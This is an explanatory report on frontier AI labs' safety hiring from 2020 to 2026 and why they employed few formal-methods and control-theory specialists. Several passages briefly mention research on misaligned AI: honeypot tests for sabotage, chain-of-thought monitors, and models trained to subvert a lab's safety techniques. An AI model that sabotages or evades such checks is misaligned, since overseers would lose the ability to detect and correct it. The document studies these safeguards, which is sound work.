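# Who frontier AI labs hired for their safety teams, 2020 to 2026, and why few were formal-methods specialists

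## Safety teams and the kinds of expertise they could draw on

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each of these three has had one or more safety teams, whose main work is preventing harm from the lab's AI systems. From 2020 to 2026, the teams mostly sought machine-learning engineers and researchers who run experiments on models. They sought few people from formal methods (mathematical techniques for stating what a system must do and proving that it does so) or control theory (the mathematics of keeping a changing system within set limits). Some prominent proposals for making advanced AI safe depend on those two fields, and there is more than one plausible reason why the labs hired so few people from them.

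### What a safety team does

The work divides roughly into research on models and putting safeguards into products. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) gives a detailed account of both at Google DeepMind, where Rohin Shah leads the AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety and Alignment Team. On the research side, team members tested whether a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before an answer, gives a monitor enough information to catch bad behaviour. They also built "honeypot" evaluations, realistic situations in which a misaligned model could attempt sabotage. Their mathematical work includes a proof that any generally competent agent must have learned a model of its world, but this theorem is about agents in general and does not show that a particular Google model meets a specification.

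On the product side, the same team helped add probes to Gemini, Google's main model, to detect misuse. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Installing probes meant changing many parts of Google's infrastructure. Shah told podcast host Rob Wiblin, in an interview recorded in December 2025, that this kind of work had become the bottleneck. Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints at once, from speed to the number of languages it supports, and a safety change can interfere with any of them.

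Anthropic separates safeguards research from deployment and policy work. Its Safeguards Research Team, announced in 2025, was set up to study jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), automated attacks on models and monitoring techniques. A broader Safeguards organisation builds the deployment infrastructure and maintains the user policies. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), its staff include experts in policy, enforcement, data science and threat intelligence as well as engineers, so a fair number of people in "safety" at a lab are neither researchers nor programmers.

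OpenAI's safety staff are harder to describe because its teams keep changing. The Next Web reported in 2026 that the company had closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, and was now placing safety inside the research organisation. In August 2026 OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Counting safety staff by team name across these years would therefore give misleading results. The work is similar to that at the other labs. For one senior safety post, OpenAI listed both setting research directions and implementing new methods in its core model training.

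### Four kinds of expertise

Machine-learning engineers build and run the software that trains and tests models. Anthropic advertised for one engineer to take charge of training reward models, which score another model's outputs by how well they match human preferences, and for another to design its platform for evaluating models. In a typical week, an engineer in either job might fix and restart a run that stalled overnight on one machine out of hundreds, add support for a new type of human feedback, and spend a day working out why scores changed when nobody had changed the model. This work produces a system on which other people can run experiments.

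Empirical alignment researchers train, test and measure real models to learn how to make AI systems behave as intended. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, an undated job advertisement, lists as a typical project training a language model to subvert the lab's own safety techniques and seeing how well it does. A researcher on that project might decide on Monday what counts as subversion, write a script on Tuesday to generate test cases, and have a result by Thursday. On Friday a colleague might reword the prompt and find that half of the effect disappears, which the researcher would then investigate the following week.

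Research and engineering jobs overlap a great deal. Anthropic puts "engineer" and "scientist" in the same job title, and Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, describe a single role, "member of technical staff", whose holders lean towards either research or engineering. Researchers on their team also have to be fairly skilled engineers.

Formal-methods specialists spend their week quite differently. They mainly do formal verification, which means proving, with a computer checking the steps, that a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must and must not do. They usually use a proof assistant such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq), in which people or AI systems write the proofs. In a typical week, a specialist writes definitions, states a theorem, and then gets stuck in the proof on a case that nobody had thought about. Often the theorem turns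 out to be false as stated, and the specialist has to add an assumption, repair the program or improve the specification. The rest of the week goes to small supporting lemmas. Success is also measured differently. *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), asked applicants to define their problem by criteria that one could in principle encode in Lean, and its example of a success was proving three properties of a construction.

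Control theorists start from equations of motion, or their equivalent for a power grid or a chemical plant. (Control theory is distinct from "AI control", the study of safeguards against untrusted models, which is an active topic inside the labs.) In a week, they might fit the equations to measurements, design a controller, and then look for a certificate, a mathematical object whose existence guarantees that the system stays safe. The classic certificate is a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that keeps falling as the system runs, which shows that the system must settle down. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's revised programme plan of May 2026, uses it as the standard example of something much easier to check than to find. After finding a certificate, control theorists simulate gusts, delays and worn parts to see which assumptions would fail first.

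### Two small guarantees

An experiment covers the cases that someone tried. A proof covers every case that fits its assumptions. Here is a very short program that finds a whole number between two others, where `//` means "divide and round down":

```
def midpoint(lo, hi):       # requires: whole numbers, 0 <= lo <= hi
    return (lo + hi) // 2   # ensures:  lo <= result <= hi
```

The "requires" line is a precondition, which the caller must meet, and the "ensures" line is a postcondition, which the program must then meet. A short proof shows that the postcondition holds for all of the infinitely many inputs that meet the precondition. Because lo ≤ hi, the sum lo + hi is at least 2·lo and at most 2·hi, so half of it is between lo and hi. Rounding down cannot take the result below lo, because lo is a whole number.

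The program satisfies its postcondition for mathematical integers, but Java's standard integers stop at 2,147,483,647. If a Java version receives 1,500,000,000 and 2,000,000,000, the sum wraps round to −794,967,296 and the "midpoint" is −397,483,648. The algebra is right, but the model of the machine's arithmetic was wrong. With a correct model, the specialist would have had to write lo + (hi − lo) // 2, which never exceeds hi and satisfies the postcondition. The specification also needs checking, because a program that always returned lo would satisfy it.

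The other example is a car travelling at 20 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/2a = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres. If the specification is "do not hit an obstacle that is more than 40 metres away when braking begins", the car meets it, provided the model of the brakes is right. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the car needs 50 metres. If the brakes take half a second to engage, it needs an extra 10 metres.

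A control theorist would turn the calculation into a rule that works at any speed. Let x be the distance to the obstacle and define h = x − v²/2a, the distance left over after a full stop. During full braking, x and v²/2a both shrink at rate v, so h stays constant. A car that has h ≥ 0 when it starts to brake therefore still has h ≥ 0 when it stops. This makes h a simple barrier function, a certificate that the system never leaves its safe region. Almost any system can then drive the car, including a neural network that nobody understands, as long as a trusted mechanism applies the brakes before h reaches zero. ARIA proposed this kind of arrangement for advanced AI, with "backup controllers" that take over from the AI system.

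### Guaranteed safe AI and the people it would need

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of proposals that extend this pattern to advanced AI. In these proposals, a system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The certificate can be a complete proof or a bound on the probability of a violation.

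| Component | Midpoint program | Braking car | Specialists it would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | How the machine does arithmetic | Deceleration and delay of the brakes | Control theorists, probability theorists, experts in the domain, machine-learning researchers |
| Safety specification | lo ≤ result ≤ hi | Do not hit the obstacle | Logicians, experts in the domain, social scientists |
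| Verifier | The argument about halving and rounding | The stopping-distance formula, or h | Formal-methods specialists, control theorists, machine-learning engineers |

The case for formal methods begins with the serious failures that testing can miss. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users got round ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. They rank verifiers from 0 to 10, and a strong guarantee needs level 8 or above. Ad hoc testing is at level 1 and automated attacks on a black-box system are at level 4, which is roughly where much of the labs' evaluation work belongs.

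The world model is the part that most obviously requires people from outside machine learning. In the paper's example of a self-driving car, the model has to cover the rest of the vehicle, other road users, the weather and human preferences. Domain experts would write some of this by hand, and the system would learn the rest from data. Critics doubt that anyone can build such a model well enough for the threats that matter most. Errors also accumulate. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a property proved relative to the model holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand over a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37%.

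The specification for the same car is a "rulebook", a ranked set of rules. Some are written in temporal logic, a notation for what must be true at which times. Writing such formulas is a job for logicians, but deciding how much risk to accept calls for other expertise. In *Safeguarded AI*, an earlier version of ARIA's plan, Dalrymple (2024) set aside money for two to four social science teams to work on that question.

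That plan is the closest thing the agenda has to a staffing list. It calls for category theory (an abstract mathematics of how structures fit together) for the underlying language, software developers with strong mathematics for the proof-checking system, and interface designers for the tools people use to inspect models and specifications. It also calls for machine-learning researchers to adapt frontier models to draft world models and search for proofs. A lab pursuing the agenda would therefore still have needed machine-learning engineers, along with several kinds of people the labs rarely employed.

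Formal-methods specialists are also not interchangeable. In its 2024 call, ARIA listed dozens of techniques, from stochastic differential equations to certificates from automated logic solvers, and did not expect any applicant to be familiar with all of them. It saw the field's division into groups of researchers who do not know each other's abstractions as part of the problem. A specialist who has spent ten years proving compilers correct may be no help with a power grid, so the supply of formal-methods specialists is hard to define.

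### Supply or demand

A research agenda is a line of work with a stated goal and method that a lab can hire a team to carry out. Did the supply of formal-methods specialists limit which agendas the labs could pursue, or did the labs choose their agendas first and so have little need for them?

Simple counts do not show whether hardly anyone had formal-methods training or plenty of people had it but the field gave them no reason to use it. Dalrymple (2023), in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, reported that fewer than 0.4% of papers at top AI conferences mentioned keywords related to mathematical proof or similar formal methods, which is consistent with either explanation. The authorship of the guaranteed safe AI paper is similarly ambiguous. Of its 17 authors, one listed an AI company (x.AI) as an affiliation and none listed OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

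Even the agenda's advocates have pointed to problems of both supply and demand. Dalrymple and colleagues observed that strong guarantees, even for simple properties of software, take "highly specialised cognitive labour", which suggests a problem of supply. In ARIA's plan, Dalrymple described a problem of demand, attributing the neglect of such guarantees to a common belief that they are impossible or impracticable.

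The explanations predict different evidence. If specialists were too scarce, the labs should have advertised posts they struggled to fill, and funders outside the labs should have met the same shortage. If the labs did not want the skills, they should have advertised few such posts, and there should be capable people working elsewhere whom nobody approached. It may also be that suitable work and suitable candidates both existed, but the labs recruited through channels that seldom brought them together. These causes can reinforce one another. A team with no verification specialist has nobody to propose a verification project, and without the project it has no reason to advertise for a specialist. An absence of advertisements therefore does not by itself show that a lab considered the approach and rejected it.

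## Whom the labs sought and hired, 2020 to 2026

The labs' public hiring posts go back to 2020, when a seven-person OpenAI team was looking for an eighth member and perhaps a ninth. The posts show fairly well what skills each lab wanted, and in several cases the person hiring also explained why, but they show much less about who got the jobs.

### OpenAI and Anthropic look for engineers, 2020 and 2021

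In the autumn of 2020 Paul Christiano led a team at OpenAI that was trying to align GPT-3, the large language model the company had released that year. In *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*, Christiano (2020) invited applications from machine-learning (ML) engineers and researchers. When a reader asked how many people the team would hire, he replied that it would hire one or two over the coming months.

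The team devoted 20% of its work to applying basic alignment methods to the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI sold to customers. It devoted 60% to extending those methods to tasks too hard for people to judge. The main example was summarising texts longer than the human trainers had time to read. Weaker models that worked on short passages helped people supervise a stronger model that worked on long ones. The last 20% went to conceptual research on tasks that nobody knew how to supervise, and to experiments on debates between people. In a team of seven, that 20% is about 1.4 people's time, so the conceptual research got less than that.

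The daily work was mostly programming. Team members wrote software for trying out new training methods, monitored training runs and worked out why a model was learning badly. They also maintained a system that assigned tasks to about 70 people, whose judgements were used in training. When a reader asked whether the engineering job would suit strong engineers and mathematicians with no ML background, Christiano answered that an ML background was very helpful. He said strong engineers who wanted to learn ML could also apply, but he didn't promise that the team would handle their applications well in that round.

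Christiano said the team chose this work because GPT-3 was similar enough to one plausible form of AGI that they could study central alignment problems on it directly, without "conjecture or speculative analogies". OpenAI also had a commercial reason to solve these problems, because customers were already using the model. In this case, the job descriptions followed from the research agenda.

A year later Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff in 2021, had a similar need and stated it more emphatically. In *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, Jones (2021) wrote that a shortage of great software engineers was limiting the lab's safety work, and that several other safety organisations had told him the same. His test for readers was whether they could, with a few weeks' work, write a new feature or fix a serious bug in a major ML library such as PyTorch and submit it as a pull request (a proposed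 change to shared code). Anyone who could do that could probably do the same with Anthropic's own code. When he met people in person, the test also included asking for their thoughts on AI and the future.

Jones's explanation was that GPT-3 had given AI safety an experimental branch. Researchers who could previously only predict what might go wrong could now run tests, but testing a large model required hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines of custom code. Few people in AI safety had put effort into learning to write such software. He added that experiments should never be the whole field. The work had also blurred the line between researchers and engineers. One of Anthropic's purest researchers had just spent a week rewriting a communication protocol, and some of its purest engineers spent weeks studying learning curves.

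Jones firmly required only that a candidate be a great software engineer and easy to get on with. Everything else was a bonus, including experience with distributed systems (many computers working on one job) and deep knowledge of a hard-to-find speciality. His examples were security, infrastructure, data, numerics and social science. The list was open-ended and formal verification would have fitted it, but he did not name it. He considered ML quite easy to pick up, and thought an engineer who already knew multivariable calculus, linear algebra and probability would need a few months of full-time study before a lack of ML knowledge stopped being the main obstacle to getting hired.

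One sceptical reader pointed out that meetings of effective altruists, a community with a strong interest in AI risk, seemed to consist mostly of software engineers. Jones replied that many of them had not heard about the need, that they often lacked experience with numerical and distributed systems, and that Anthropic wanted "very, very good" engineers. Another reader complained that "great" was too vague to be useful. Jones said that he and other engineers had tried seriously to define it more exactly, but had lost sight of the quality they were looking for.

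This exchange matters for the scarcity explanation because Anthropic reported that it could not find enough software engineers who met its standard, even though software engineering is one of the largest technical professions. It did not report a similar shortage of formal-methods specialists. They may have been easy to find, but it is more likely that Anthropic was not looking for them.

### DeepMind's two alignment teams, 2022

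In the spring of 2022, DeepMind, which became Google DeepMind a year later, was recruiting for two alignment teams. The Alignment Team ran many small projects to generate approaches, and the Scalable Alignment Team tried the most promising ones on the strongest models available. Both wanted research scientists and research engineers, and the Scalable Alignment Team also wanted software engineers and cognitive scientists.

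The post for cognitive scientists required a research record in cognitive science but no experience of ML. The team was working on debate, in which two AI agents argue for and against an answer in front of a human judge. Whether debate works depends partly on how people weigh arguments, so the team needed someone who could design experiments on human judgement. A lab could therefore open a post to a specialist from well outside ML when its research agenda included a problem for that person to solve. DeepMind described no problem in 2022 that called for a theorem prover or a control theorist.

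DeepMind did not require ML experience from software engineers, but it did require experience with high-performance code and large shared codebases. The rough test for research engineers was whether they could reproduce a typical ML paper in a few hundred hours. Engineers did not need a PhD. Research scientists could in principle do without one if they had comparable research skill, though DeepMind did not expect to see such candidates.

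Once hired, members of the Alignment Team had a lot of freedom. To start a project, they had to convince their manager that it would reduce existential risk about as well as the alternatives, and then find enough collaborators. A formal-methods specialist hired as an engineer could have proposed a verification project under these rules. Finding collaborators would probably have been harder than convincing the manager, because the lab had not hired other people who would have understood the project.

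### Superalignment, 2023 and 2024

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike were to lead it, with four years to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) called the task "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and invited successful machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment to switch to it. Crouse's *OpenAI Is Hiring Researchers to Wrangle 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) reported openings for research engineers, research scientists and research managers. The engineer and scientist jobs paid between $245,000 and $450,000 a year, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI is hiring for new Superalignment team* (2023).

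The research plan was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use large amounts of computing power to multiply its work. The team would train the system using AI models that helped people judge tasks they could not judge alone. It would check the system by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the model. It would also train some misaligned models on purpose to see whether its methods caught them. All of these are ML experiments. OpenAI said a solution would include evidence and arguments that convinced the ML and safety community, which is a much looser standard than the one in guaranteed safe AI, a certificate that an independent program can check.

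OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it. Both leaders had left, and the remaining staff of about 25 moved to other groups. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it never received anything close to the promised share and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who ran the company, then set out an approach to safety that included a "very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn described this as a shift towards testing models under development and away from theoretical ways of making future models safe. If he was right, theorists had even less of an opening at OpenAI after Superalignment than before.

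OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, which took over from Superalignment in September 2024, was smaller and had only six members when OpenAI closed it, according to *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？*, a Chinese-language article on the labs' safety teams (苗, 2026). Mark Chen, the chief research officer, later put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, vice-president for research and safety, so that they could influence models and releases earlier. Consistent with this, most of the company's 2026 job advertisements ask for people who can work directly on training runs.

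### Google DeepMind's calls of 2025 and 2026

By 2025 Google DeepMind's two alignment teams had become the AGI Safety and Alignment Team. Early that year Rohin Shah was recruiting research scientists and research engineers for it. He planned to hire mainly engineers in the first batch and a more even mix later in the year, and he encouraged strong software engineers with only some ML background to apply for the engineering role. He said people were by far the team's biggest bottleneck. He guessed that increasing staff by a given percentage, up to about 25%, would help about ten times as much as increasing computing power by the same percentage. A year earlier, Superalignment's staff had complained of too little computing power.

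Shah also said that he preferred "roofshots" to attempts at a breakthrough. Roofshots are fairly obvious projects where the main thing is to notice that they are needed and then do them well. He favoured projects that Google would eventually build into its own models, and projects that needed something only a lab has, such as the weights of the best models or a lot of computing power. When a team member wanted to do important work of another kind, he was more likely than before to suggest an outside collaboration. Much formal-methods research needs nothing that only a lab has, so under this policy it would probably have gone to outside groups even if Shah had thought it worth doing.

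The July 2026 call was the most open of all and named no field of study. Farquhar and Shah wrote that they preferred to hire excellent people and adapt the team to them, rather than look for any one "type" of person, though the team's growing list of continuing duties had left them less room to do this than before. They especially wanted people who took the risks of AGI seriously, took initiative and worked well with others.

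Candidates send a CV and a short note in plain language. Those who pass have a brief screening interview, then about four longer interviews, and finally meetings to match them with a team. They may use coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs) in all the engineering interviews. Farquhar and Shah expected most people who chose not to use them to fail, because they cared about how productive a candidate would be with such tools. Knowing a particular programming library by heart therefore matters less, which could help someone from another field. The work would still be mostly research on models and putting its results into practice, with more effort going into deep alignment and control.

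### The 2026 advertisements, line by line

Individual job advertisements are more specific than general calls. Anthropic advertised for its Alignment Science team with one list of main skills and another of extra ones, and the wording of both had not changed since *Research Engineer, Alignment Science* in April 2024. The pay range was $280,000 to $600,000 in 2024, $315,000 to $340,000 by January 2026, and $350,000 to $500,000 by March. The skills lists stayed the same even though models became far more capable over those two years and Anthropic added new research topics, including the possible welfare of the models themselves.

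Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), which advertises the equivalent job in London, lists minimum and preferred qualifications separately. It prioritizes five areas: deep alignment, stress testing, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control of AI agents, and "amplified oversight" (using AI to help people supervise AI).

OpenAI divided its posts more finely, into five. The broadest, *Researcher, Alignment*, covers evaluations, training and new ways for people to supervise models. *Researcher, Alignment Science* is about training models to follow a user's intent and admit their mistakes. A *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* would build systems that watch what AI agents do, and a *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* would study whether a model's chain of thought stays readable enough to monitor. *Researcher, Misalignment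 Research* is a senior post for someone to attack models and safety measures and find out how they fail. OpenAI did not separate required from preferred qualifications, so the "preferred" column below contains only what it explicitly marked as optional.

| Post | Main skills and experience | Preferred or optional | Degree | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Alignment Science | Significant software, ML or research engineering; some empirical AI research; some familiarity with technical safety research | Papers in ML, language processing or AI safety; language models; reinforcement learning; computing clusters and shared codebases | Bachelor's in a related field, or equivalent experience | $350,000–$500,000 |
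| Google DeepMind, Research Engineer | Three years in software development, ML engineering or ML research; work with research teams | Applied research on the safety of frontier systems; training large models | Bachelor's in computer science or software engineering, or equivalent practical experience | Not given |
| OpenAI, Alignment | Engineering of large ML systems; deep understanding of alignment methods; building interfaces for data | None marked | PhD or equivalent research experience in computer science, data science, cognitive science or similar | $295,000–$500,000 |
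| OpenAI, Alignment Science | Training, evaluating or debugging large models; Python and PyTorch; mathematical rigour; reinforcement learning or related work; strong record in technical problem solving | None marked | None mentioned | $250,000–$445,000 |
| OpenAI, Alignment Oversight | Training, evaluating or debugging large models; reinforcement learning, oversight or related work; strong engineering | None marked | None mentioned | $250,000–$445,000 |
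| OpenAI, CoT Monitorability | Training, evaluating or debugging large models; depth in alignment, interpretability or model behaviour | Direct work on interpreting chains of thought | None mentioned | $250,000–$445,000 |
| OpenAI, Misalignment Research | Four years or more in AI red-teaming, security, adversarial ML or related work; strong research record; large codebases | A degree | PhD, master's or equivalent, explicitly optional | $295,000–$445,000 |

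None of the seven advertisements mentions formal methods, formal verification, theorem proving, proof assistants or control theory as a skill or topic of work. The word "control" appears several times, but it refers to AI control. OpenAI's post for Alignment Science uses "verify" to mean that a model should check its own work and report honestly on it.

A formal-methods specialist with a computer science degree, who had spent five years proving a compiler correct at a company that works with university researchers, would meet all of Google DeepMind's minimum qualifications and probably neither of the preferred ones. For Anthropic, the same person would have significant engineering experience but no empirical AI research to show. The best match is OpenAI's Alignment Science post, for which OpenAI welcomes mathematical rigour and accepts mathematics contests and systems work as evidence of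 ability. However, the first two items on that post's list are hands-on experience with large models and excellent skills in ML software. The specialist could have applied for any of these jobs, but would have been competing against people who had spent the same five years training models.

Degrees were not much of a barrier. Three of the five OpenAI posts list none, and Anthropic told candidates they did not need formal credentials, although it also asked for a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. OpenAI used the strictest wording in a reposted version of *Researcher, Safety Oversight*, where it asked for a PhD or other degree in computer science, ML or a related field, along with four years in AI safety and four in research engineering. That experience is much harder for an outsider to get than a degree, particularly in such a young field.

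Seven advertisements are a small sample, and five of them are from one company. They are also all for posts on the central alignment and safety teams, so they would not show whether a lab wanted a verification specialist in another department, for example to check its security software.

### Physicists, neuroscientists and weapons experts

The labs also took people from other sciences. In 2024 Anthropic described its staff as having experience in physics and policy as well as ML, and it told applicants that AI research had as much in common with physics and biology as with traditional computer science. Jared Kaplan was a theoretical physicist before he helped found Anthropic. Neel Nanda, who later led interpretability research at Google DeepMind, had a degree in mathematics, and Jack Lindsey moved from computational neuroscience to interpretability at Anthropic. All three retrained and then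 did empirical work on models. Their careers show that outsiders could get in by learning ML, but are little evidence of whether a lab would have employed them to keep using the methods of their old fields.

In 2026 Anthropic did that for a different group of specialists, advertising for a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives who would help keep its model Claude from assisting weapon-makers, as Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) reported in March. The requirements in Anthropic's *Policy Manager* are very different from those in the table. Candidates needed a PhD in chemistry, chemical engineering or a related field with a focus on explosives or chemical weapons, at least five to eight years' experience of defence against such weapons, and knowledge of "dirty bombs", which use explosives to scatter radioactive material. The pay was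 $245,000 to $285,000.

By July there were many more such posts. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 openings at Anthropic for people to prevent misuse, including analysts of nuclear and radiological harms, financial scams and cybercrime. The jobs called for practical expertise in subjects such as biology or explosives, and most paid in the middle or upper $200,000s. OpenAI was looking for a researcher on biological and chemical risks at $295,000 to $445,000. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company had to name the exact harm in the job titles to recruit the right candidates.

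The chemical weapons defence posts are the best available comparison for the missing formal-methods posts. Specialists in chemical weapons defence are scarce too, and few would think of applying to an AI company. Anthropic put the speciality in the job title, asked for a doctorate and years of experience, and advertised publicly. It evidently knew how to look for rare expertise, so scarcity alone is a weaker explanation for the lack of formal-methods posts.

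The comparison is imperfect, though, because a chemist can contribute to tests the lab already runs by judging whether a model's answer would help someone make a nerve agent. A verification specialist needs a precise specification, a formal model of the system and usually several colleagues, so hiring one person would achieve little unless the lab also started a research project. Hiring a chemist was a smaller decision, which may have made it easier for Anthropic.

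### ByteDance's new team

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, showed the same preferences in October 2026, when it set up an Alignment & Preparedness department in Seed, its AI research unit. It began a worldwide search for ten researchers to work in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. Seed promised the team computing power comparable to that of its frontier-model teams, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). A state-backed newspaper called the department the first of its kind at a Chinese frontier lab.

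The work planned for ByteDance Seed's new department is similar to safety work at the American and British labs. 凤凰网's *字节Seed新部门，全球招募10位顶尖研究员攻坚AGI安全* (2026), a report by a Chinese news site, describes the recruitment notice. Researchers would develop safety training for every stage of building a model, from the first training on large amounts of text to later reinforcement learning, and would set models to attack and defend against one another automatically. They would also work on rules for model behaviour, safety evaluations and ways to monitor, block and trace unknown risks. Neither that report nor AsiaOne's mentions proofs or formal specifications.

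ByteDance started the department before the ten new people joined, by moving in its existing Responsible AI team and some members of its Chat team, according to an internal email reported in the business site 财经网's *字节跳动Seed单独设立大模型安全与对齐部门* (2026). The department therefore began with people who already worked on the company's models. As a newcomer, ByteDance may have copied the established labs, or it may have had similar models and reached similar conclusions. Either way, the preference for empirical ML skills extended beyond the small social circle around the three Western labs.

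### From advertisements to actual staff

As ByteDance's transfers illustrate, job advertisements do not reliably show who joined a safety team. OpenAI likewise started Superalignment with its previous alignment team and people from elsewhere in the company, so it is unknown how many of the roughly 25 people on the team at the end came through the 2023 openings. Other recruits came to the labs through personal contacts or training programmes such as MATS. One advertisement can lead to ten hires or none, and managers often hire people who do not match what they asked for. Some formal-methods specialists worked at the labs even though no advertisement had asked for their skills.

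Published staff counts don't fill this gap because they measure only how many people there are. The most detailed, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents (two half-time people count as one) worked on technical AI safety worldwide, and about 500 on non-technical subjects such as policy and advocacy. In 2022, McAleese had estimated the technical figure at about 300.

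McAleese listed organisations and estimated the staff of each from its team page, LinkedIn and its publications. He described the final number for each organisation as "an intuitive guess". He estimated 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. These 85 FTEs are about 14% of the total, so most people in technical AI safety worked elsewhere. The only organisation in the category "Provably safe AI" is ARIA, with one FTE, and that figure cannot include the researchers ARIA funds at other institutions.

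Two versions of the estimate are in circulation, 620 active FTEs and 604, both close to "about 600". They differ mainly because Apart Research, an organisation that runs research sprints, was listed twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs. McAleese removed the duplicate after a reader spotted it. The rows of the corrected table add up to 629, and subtracting 25 for three organisations that had closed gives 604. The table's printed total is still the older figure, 645.

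Other errors could be larger. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people, and a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley counted about 18 full-time-equivalent technical staff there, compared with 10 on the list. The list also leaves out many academics and Chinese groups. The growth rate of 21% a year is even less certain. McAleese assumed that each organisation had always been as large as it was in 2025, which makes the early totals too high and the growth rate too low.

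The counts depend much more on how safety work is defined than on any of these corrections. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, which summarises Olson's (2026) rough count in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, gives about 373 safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of a combined workforce of more than 11,000. It puts about 200 of them at OpenAI, 13 times McAleese's estimate from six months earlier. Anthropic told Axios that it employed hundreds of people dedicated to safety, while McAleese estimated 40. The larger figures probably include many of the enforcement analysts, policy staff and product engineers who make up much of a lab's safety organisation, whereas McAleese tried to count only full-time technical researchers.

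No lab appears to have published a count of its safety staff by academic background, and neither McAleese nor Olson provides one. McAleese categorises whole organisations. He lists all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs under interpretability, so a logician among them would be counted there too. The numbers are also so small that four people trained in formal methods would make up nearly 5% of the 85 technical safety staff at the three labs, and neither the advertisements nor the headcounts would reveal them.

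## The case that specialists were too scarce

According to this explanation, a frontier lab that wanted mathematical guarantees in, say, 2022 would have found too few people able to write the specifications, model the system's surroundings and finish the proofs. It also holds that labs built their safety teams around experiments partly because they could hire experimenters. The argument has to be pieced together from several authors, most of whom were writing about software in general rather than recruitment at AI labs.

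### Who reports a shortage

Miyazono (2025), *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following*, a talk on AI and cybersecurity, comes closest to making this case. Evan Miyazono, who founded the nonprofit Atlas Computing, argued that developers should use formal verification far more widely even though qualified specialists were scarce. He expected AI to close the gap before long. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist and core author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, wrote that people can already model systems in Lean and prove them safe, but that the work is laborious and they usually attempt it only when the stakes are high. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, expected provable safety to become feasible soon with help from advanced AI rather than from large numbers of human provers.

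The best evidence of a shortage comes from the US defence department, an employer that does want formal-methods skills. A Senate committee told the department to plan how to bring formal methods out of its research agency, DARPA, and into ordinary production. *Provable Security* (Shull, 2026), a presentation by the official responsible for advanced computing and software, lists four reasons why this has been difficult: "workforce gaps" in government and industry, the need for verification experts and development teams to coordinate closely, unclear policy, and a mistaken belief that the methods always cost too much and take too long. Shull does not say how many people are missing. The department also counts more than 20 successful transfers of the technology into its purchasing programmes, so the shortage evidently slowed adoption without preventing it.

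The argument is that guarantees for advanced AI require a great deal of expert proof work, which few people can do. Most of those people have other jobs, know little about machine learning or have no particular interest in AI safety. A lab that chose a provable-safety agenda would therefore have had nobody to carry it out. How convincing this is depends on how much work the agenda needs.

### The labour arithmetic

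The usual yardstick is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the core program that controls a computer's memory and decides what other programs may do. The seL4 team used Isabelle to prove that the kernel's code, about 8,700 lines in the language C, does what its specification requires. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the verification took 20 person-years, a person-year being one person's full-time work for a year. That gives a rate:

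8,700 lines ÷ 20 person-years = 435 lines per person-year

This is about two lines per working day. At the same rate, 500,000 lines would take

500,000 ÷ 435 ≈ 1,150 person-years

Half a million lines is within the range Jones gave for the code needed to test a large model. The estimated 600 people working in technical AI safety worldwide in 2025 would need almost two years to verify that much code, even if all of them could write machine-checked proofs. OpenAI would have needed nearly 290 verification specialists to finish within Superalignment's four-year deadline, but the whole team had about 25 people when it closed.

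Money would not have been the main obstacle. At $425,000 a year, the middle of the range Anthropic advertised for alignment researchers in 2026, the salaries come to about $490 million. That is a lot for a safety project, but companies that spend billions on computing could have afforded it. They still could not have hired 290 specialists if fewer were willing to come.

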